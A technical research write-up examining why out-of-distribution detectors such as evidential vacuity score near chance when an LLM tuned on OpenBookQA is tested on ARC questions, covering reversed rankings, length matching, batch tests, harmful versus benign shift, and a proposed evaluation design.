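A score unaffected by distribution change would have an AUROC near 0.5 on every OOD set. With the same Llama3-8B models, matched-K vacuity had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.92 on MMLU mathematics, so it responds to some difference between elementary science and mathematics. The weak result for OBQA and ARC-Easy therefore shows only that their scores overlap.

An AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that two sets have similar score distributions, since the distributions can differ in ways that no single threshold separates. McNamara checked this for one case, standard EDL in Implementation A, by plotting the cumulative distribution of vacuity for each set. The two curves nearly coincided, including among the most uncertain questions.

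The overlap could arise in the model's hidden state or in the step from the hidden state to the score. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separated the two for image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier on the network's features to tell ImageNet photographs from OOD ones, and used its AUROC on new images as a proxy for the best any detector could do with those features. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets. They then limited Mahalanobis distance to the most useful feature directions, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. Choosing those directions required OOD examples, and the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

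In a simpler experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the OOD set. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. Dog features overlapped heavily with cat features because the network had not been trained to distinguish them.

The corresponding check for OBQA and ARC is to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their hidden states. If it separated them well, the hidden states would contain the difference and the vacuity score would be failing to reflect it. If it did no better than chance, a new formula for the score would probably not help.

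Sometimes the test set is at fault. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined the collections that researchers commonly use as OOD sets for ImageNet, and found that in some of them more than half of the images contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. Suppose a share c of an OOD set actually follows the ID distribution, and a detector has an AUROC of A on the rest. Its overall AUROC is then

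(1 − c)A + c/2

A detector that is perfect on the rest would score 0.75 if c = 0.5 and 0.55 if c = 0.9. Deciding which ARC questions OBQA's writers could equally well have written is much harder than checking a photograph for a listed object.

### A reversed ranking

For Qwen3.5-9B-Base with standard EDL, the AUROC on ARC-Easy was 0.376, so a random ARC-Easy question had lower vacuity than a random OBQA question in about 62% of pairs. Vacuity separated the two sets somewhat, but in the wrong direction. Maximum probability gave 0.377, so the reversal isn't specific to vacuity.

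Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on ARC-Easy to 0.624 but lower the AUROC on MMLU mathematics from 0.881 to 0.119, so neither direction gives an AUROC above 0.5 on both sets.

The most likely cause is that ARC-Easy is easier for the newer model than OBQA. Samplawski and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B on OBQA and found that it was more accurate on ARC-Easy than on OBQA. If the newer model behaves similarly, it should be more confident on ARC-Easy, which means more evidence and lower vacuity. Comparing the newer model's accuracy on the two sets would test this.

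Scores based on distance can also reverse for a geometric reason. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) summarized each text by nine numbers that describe how its representation changes across the layers of a language model, mainly Qwen3-0.6B. The score was the Mahalanobis distance of those numbers from the average for 200 to 250 ID texts. The ID texts were ordinary messages, and the OOD texts were toxic messages, spam or jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training).

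#### Matching for length

Spam and ordinary messages tend to differ in length, so Saghir first sorted texts into bins by token count and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each bin. The comparison included scores adapted from earlier methods. Input-D²H measures how representations disperse and drift, and Input-TV measures how much a text's distance from the ID data varies between layers.

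| Score | OOD texts | AUROC, all lengths | AUROC, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 |
| Input-D²H | Jailbreaks | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| Input-TV | Spam | 0.528 | 0.805 |
| Nine-feature distance | Hate speech | 0.379 | 0.395 |

Length can therefore create apparent detection or hide real detection. Matching texts by length also changes which texts are in the test. For the nine-feature distance, it kept only 30% of the spam data, and the matched results describe only the lengths that both groups share. The reversal on hate speech remained after matching, so length doesn't explain it.

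#### Useful features and a backward distance

Next, Saghir trained a linear classifier on the same nine features, using labelled ID and OOD texts. As a further control, Saghir used the same labels to fit a flexible curve that predicts from the single distance whether a text is ID or OOD. These are the AUROCs on new texts, matched for length.

| OOD texts | Labelled classifier, nine features | Labelled curve, distance only | Distance, larger means OOD |
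|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.656 | 0.537 | 0.457 |
| Hate speech | 0.644 | 0.547 | 0.444 |

The features contain useful information about both kinds of toxic text. Reducing the nine numbers to one distance seems to lose most of it, since even the labelled curve recovers little. The fixed rule that larger distances mean OOD then turns what is left into a below-chance ranking.

Mean squared distance from the ID reference splits into two terms:

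mean squared distance = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + tr(PC)

Here μ and P are the ID mean and inverse covariance matrix from the Mahalanobis score, and ν and C are the mean and covariance of the group of texts the detector is scoring. The trace, tr, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The left-hand term measures how far the group's centre is from the reference, and the right-hand term measures the group's spread around its own centre.

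For example, take a single feature with μ = 0 and P = 1. Two ID texts at −3 and 3 have their centre at 0 and a spread term of 9, so their mean squared distance from μ is 9. Two OOD texts at 1 and 3 have their centre at 2, which contributes 4, and a spread term of 1, so their mean squared distance is 5. The OOD texts are closer to μ on average even though their centre is farther away.

This happened with hate speech, where the centre term was 0.38 higher for the OOD texts than for the ID texts and the spread term was 2.08 lower. Saghir then moved each OOD text's features towards or away from their own centre until the spread terms were equal. AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on ToxicChat, but it fell from 0.742 to 0.636 on spam, where the OOD texts had been more spread out than the ID ones. The adjustment requires knowing which texts are OOD, so it can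 only be used to diagnose a detector.

Average distances also don't fully determine the ranking. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, equalizing the spread made the mean squared distance larger for OOD texts than for in-distribution texts, but AUROC rose only from 0.467 to 0.488.

Ten other evaluations showed no clear reversal. Five AUROCs were clearly above 0.5 and five were inconclusive. The models were also small, with at most four billion parameters. Still, a difference in spread may also explain the reversed ranking of anatomy questions in Salimbeni and colleagues' medical experiment. The split doesn't apply directly to vacuity, because vacuity isn't a distance from a mean.

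Reversals can be handled by choosing the score's direction on labelled validation data. Across Saghir's four main tasks, this raised the mean AUROC from 0.575 to 0.625. But it requires OOD examples, which may not be available for the next unfamiliar dataset. Choosing the direction on the test set itself would turn an AUROC of 0.376 into 0.624, but it wouldn't show that anyone could have known the right direction beforehand.

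### Differences that show only in a batch

An AUROC of 0.546 is almost useless for deciding about one question, but it may still be too far from 0.5 to be a sampling accident. The Mann–Whitney test checks this. If m ID scores and n OOD scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the AUROC, A, has a mean of 0.5 and a known standard error, so

z = (A − 0.5) / √[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

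is approximately standard normal. The z values below are this reference's own calculation from the AUROCs and set sizes that McNamara reports. All are for vacuity with standard EDL and matched K, with 500 OBQA questions as the ID set and ARC-Easy as the OOD set.

| Model and implementation | OOD questions | AUROC | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, A | 2,376 | 0.546 | 3.2 |
| Llama3-8B, B | 2,278 | 0.494 | −0.4 |
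| Qwen3.5-9B, B | 2,278 | 0.376 | −8.7 |

If the two sets of scores had the same distribution, a z of at least 3.2 in absolute value would occur about once in 800 tests. Implementation A's scores on ARC-Easy therefore differ slightly from its scores on OBQA. Implementation B shows no sign of a difference in ranking. The reversed Qwen result shows by far the clearest difference of the three.

The test accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, but not for chance in training. The two Llama3-8B rows use the same method and nearly the same questions, yet lead to opposite conclusions. Several training runs would be needed to support a claim about the method rather than just about one trained model.

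The formula also gives the batch size a weak detector needs. With roughly 620 ID and 620 OOD questions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.546 has about an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested batch detection on images of digits and objects. They altered the test images with noise, rotations and other changes, or removed images from one class, and compared several ways of detecting the change. The best method overall compared an ordinary classifier's output probabilities on familiar and new images, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class and correcting for the number of tests. The table gives the share of cases in which this method detected the shift at the 5% level.

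| Size of shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Large | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it can detect differences that AUROC misses. In the earlier example, half the OOD scores lie below every ID score and half lie above. AUROC is at chance there, but the gap is 0.5, which would be detectable in a modest batch.

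A batch test checks whether a set of inputs has shifted as a whole. Rabanser and colleagues state that their method can't decide whether any single image is in- or out-of-distribution. It also works less well when only part of the batch has changed. With 100 images, it detected the shift in 64% of cases when all of them had changed and in 25% when a tenth had.

### Shift without harm

A detector may have little to flag on ARC-Easy. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) calls a shift harmful only if it increases a model's error, and notes that traditional shift detectors can't distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes the model's expected loss under normal conditions as a baseline and tests, as new data arrive, whether the current expected loss is too far above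 it.

By that standard, the shift to ARC-Easy barely hurts performance, since the Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B models tuned on OBQA did about as well on it as on OBQA, or slightly better.

That comparison can hide a loss if ARC-Easy's questions are easier. Llama2-7B scored seven points higher on ARC-Easy when tuned on that set than when tuned on OBQA, so the OBQA-tuned version fell short of what the model could reach there.

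A shift can also be easy to detect and harmless. Rabanser and colleagues split a collection of photographed objects so that the training images showed each object from one side and the test images from the other. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also found a shift between the standard training and test images of the MNIST handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This shift was highly significant (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the sixes) but made no practical difference.

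To estimate harm when labels are scarce, they trained a classifier to separate old data from new, picked the examples it most confidently assigned to the new data, and had only those labelled. Low accuracy on these examples was a sign that the shift was harmful. A good estimate required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the test examples. ARC is already labelled, so a researcher can measure accuracy directly.

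The MOOD benchmark shows what can go wrong when detecting shift is confused with detecting unsafe conversations. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, and combined them with OOD detectors. They tested them on data that included harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. With thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili ones, but adding Mahalanobis distance raised the rate to 98.4%. The combination detected the shift very well, but every flag was a false alarm for a user who cared about safety. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's reference data cut the rate to 7.6%, while the average share of unsafe conversations caught stayed at 44.8%.

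### What success on mathematics leaves open

The high AUROCs on MMLU mathematics refute the claim that vacuity detects nothing, but they don't show that it detects a change of domain. Mathematics questions are also harder for these models, and that difficulty alone could raise vacuity.

Li, Lu and colleagues showed a similar confusion with ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. These photographs are in-distribution, but each has more than one correct label, so models are less certain about them. When the researchers used only such photographs as the ID set, confidence scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

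Hidden states can also reflect how difficult questions are. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) grouped questions by the share that a model answered correctly and measured how widely the hidden representations in each group were spread. In one dataset, the spread for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.089 when every answer was correct and 0.076 when 30% were. The same trend appeared in MMLU, ARC-Challenge and three quite different datasets. A detector that uses hidden states may therefore also respond to difficulty.

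A partial check is to compare only the OBQA and mathematics questions that the model answers correctly. If AUROC fell to about 0.5, difficulty would be a good explanation for the original result. A better check would include easy mathematics and hard elementary science, so that subject and difficulty varied separately.

Success on a far set is also weak evidence of success on near ones. A program that looked for equations would detect university algebra very well but would not work on ARC. Salimbeni and colleagues found the same pattern in a real detector, which scored almost perfectly on law and below chance on anatomy.

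Even a high AUROC may not be enough for practical use. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of machine-written text on one benchmark and tested them on others. Their positive class is machine-written text rather than OOD text, but the metrics work the same way. The table compares AUROC with recall at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts.

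| Trained on → tested on | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE → FAID | 0.920 | 4.2% |
| MAGE → IntelLabs | 0.931 | 52.9% |
| FAID → IntelLabs | 0.949 | 83.2% |

The AUROCs differ by 0.03, but the recalls differ by a factor of 20. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a few human-written texts with very high scores can raise a strict threshold. Vacuity's AUROC of 0.92 on mathematics could therefore mean good or poor detection at a strict threshold, and only the individual scores would show which.

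### Large losses with weak detection

A weak score is a real failure if the model gets much worse and the detector gives no sign of it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report such cases for code models. They fine-tuned five models on seven tasks and tested them on programs that differed in, for example, syntactic structure or variable names.

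On one set of Python programs, a change in syntactic structure lowered classification accuracy by 12.6 to 15.7 points, depending on the model. None of nine detectors had an AUROC above 0.59 for this kind of shift. Shi and colleagues conclude that how much a shift lowers performance is largely separate from how easy it is to detect.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the accuracies come from one dataset and the AUROCs are averages over all the classification datasets. Accuracy fell clearly on two of the five datasets, hardly changed on two others and rose by one or two points on the fifth. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.585. If it scored 0.5 on the three datasets where accuracy did not clearly fall, it must have averaged about 0.71 on the other two. The AUROC for each dataset is needed to check whether it did.

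Their results are more convincing for code search, where the task is to find the program that matches a written description. Changing the words and names in the programs lowered the models' mean reciprocal rank (100% if the right program always comes first) by 12 to 20 points for Java and 30 to 41 points for Python. Performance fell sharply on both datasets, so averaging over them doesn't mix harmful shifts with harmless ones. One detector, which measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the candidate programs, had an average AUROC of 0.493, no better than chance. Another, which used the relevance score of the best match, reached 0.873 on the same shift.

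The failure was therefore specific to one score, the entropy of the ranking. A researcher who had tried only that score might have concluded that the shift was undetectable. Weak results for vacuity and maximum probability on ARC likewise do not show that the shift there is undetectable.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Weak results on ARC are consistent with the argument by Li, Lu and colleagues that most detectors don't measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Confidence scores measure whether the model is unsure which label is right, and distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual. The model can still be confident about an OOD input, or the input's features can be typical. The researchers see no simple fix as long as the underlying model learns only from ID data.

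One of their examples closely resembles the pair OBQA and ARC. They tested a BART language model trained on the sentence-pair dataset MNLI on SNLI, which poses the same task with different sentences. At thresholds that accepted 95% of the MNLI items, the confidence scores also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI items, so they detected the change of dataset no better than accepting 95% of items at random would have.

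They also find a conflict between detecting a shift and staying accurate under it. A model that generalizes well stays confident on the new data, and training it to be less confident can make it less accurate. They trained an image classifier to be uncertain on a set of outliers, which improved its detection of most new classes but lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in altered images. A method that raised vacuity on ARC might likewise lower the model's accuracy there.

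Measuring how improbable an input is under the ID distribution doesn't fully solve the problem either. In their toy example, ID and OOD values are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but the ID mean is 0 and the OOD mean is 2. A detector built on the exact ID distribution ranks values by their distance from 0 and gets an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking values from low to high gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing that OOD values tend to be higher, which ID data can't show.

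The argument is right about what these scores measure, but the scores can still be useful. Uncertainty about the answer separates OBQA from mathematics fairly well because mathematics questions leave the model unsure. The link between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the pair of datasets, so a researcher has to test it for each kind of shift that matters. Part of the argument concerns inputs from new classes. ARC has none, so the conflict with good generalization matters more here.

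### From results to conclusions

The table lists patterns that a researcher might find after tuning a model on OBQA, with the conclusion that each supports.

| Pattern of results | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| High AUROC on ARC only when K differs | The scoring created the result |
| Near 0.5 on ARC and on a far set | The score or the code may not work at all |
| Near 0.5 on ARC, high on mathematics | The score responds to something in mathematics, perhaps difficulty, and not to the change of question source |
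| Well below 0.5 on ARC | The score carries information but ranks the sets backward |
| Near 0.5, but a batch test finds a difference | The shift affects the scores too little to judge single questions |
| Near 0.5, but a labelled classifier separates the hidden states | The model represents the difference and the score loses it |
| High at first, near 0.5 after length matching | The score mainly detected length |
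| Near 0.5, with no loss of accuracy | The detector missed a shift that did little harm on average |
| Near 0.5, with a large loss of accuracy | The detector failed where it mattered |

Several rows can apply at once. Qwen3.5-9B's results on ARC-Easy fit the row for reversed rankings. They also fit the row for harmless shifts if the model is as accurate there as its predecessor was.

### A test design

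A test that could tell these explanations apart would build on McNamara's corrected evaluation and add several controls.

1. **Matched K.** Use question sets that really have the same number of options, so that none has to be dropped.
2. **One change at a time.** Vary the source, subject and format separately, as in the eight-set experiment outlined earlier. Shen, Wang and colleagues came close to this for subject matter by training on nine of a benchmark's ten domains and testing on the tenth, with the same text generators throughout. Their detector lost less than it did on a wholly different benchmark, but it still lost a good deal.
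3. **A far set as a positive control.** Include MMLU mathematics or another set that the score ought to detect. If the score fails there too, look for a fault in the code before drawing any conclusion about ARC. Bitterwolf and colleagues use synthetic images as "unit tests" for a similar purpose.
4. **Matched length.** Report AUROC before and after matching, along with the share of questions that remain. If there are enough questions, match for difficulty as well.
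5. **A fixed direction.** Decide in advance whether high scores mean OOD, and report values below 0.5 as they stand.
6. **A batch test.** Apply Mann–Whitney and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to batches of several sizes, and repeat the training, since two runs of one method can disagree.
7. **A measure of harm.** Compare the model's accuracy and calibration on the OOD set with its own results on OBQA and with those of a model tuned on the OOD set. The second comparison helps to separate unfamiliar questions from hard ones.

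Most of these checks need no new data. The batch tests and length matching require only the saved scores and the question text, and measuring accuracy also requires the answer keys, which come with every set. The repeated training runs would take additional compute, and someone would have to write the questions that differ in only one respect.
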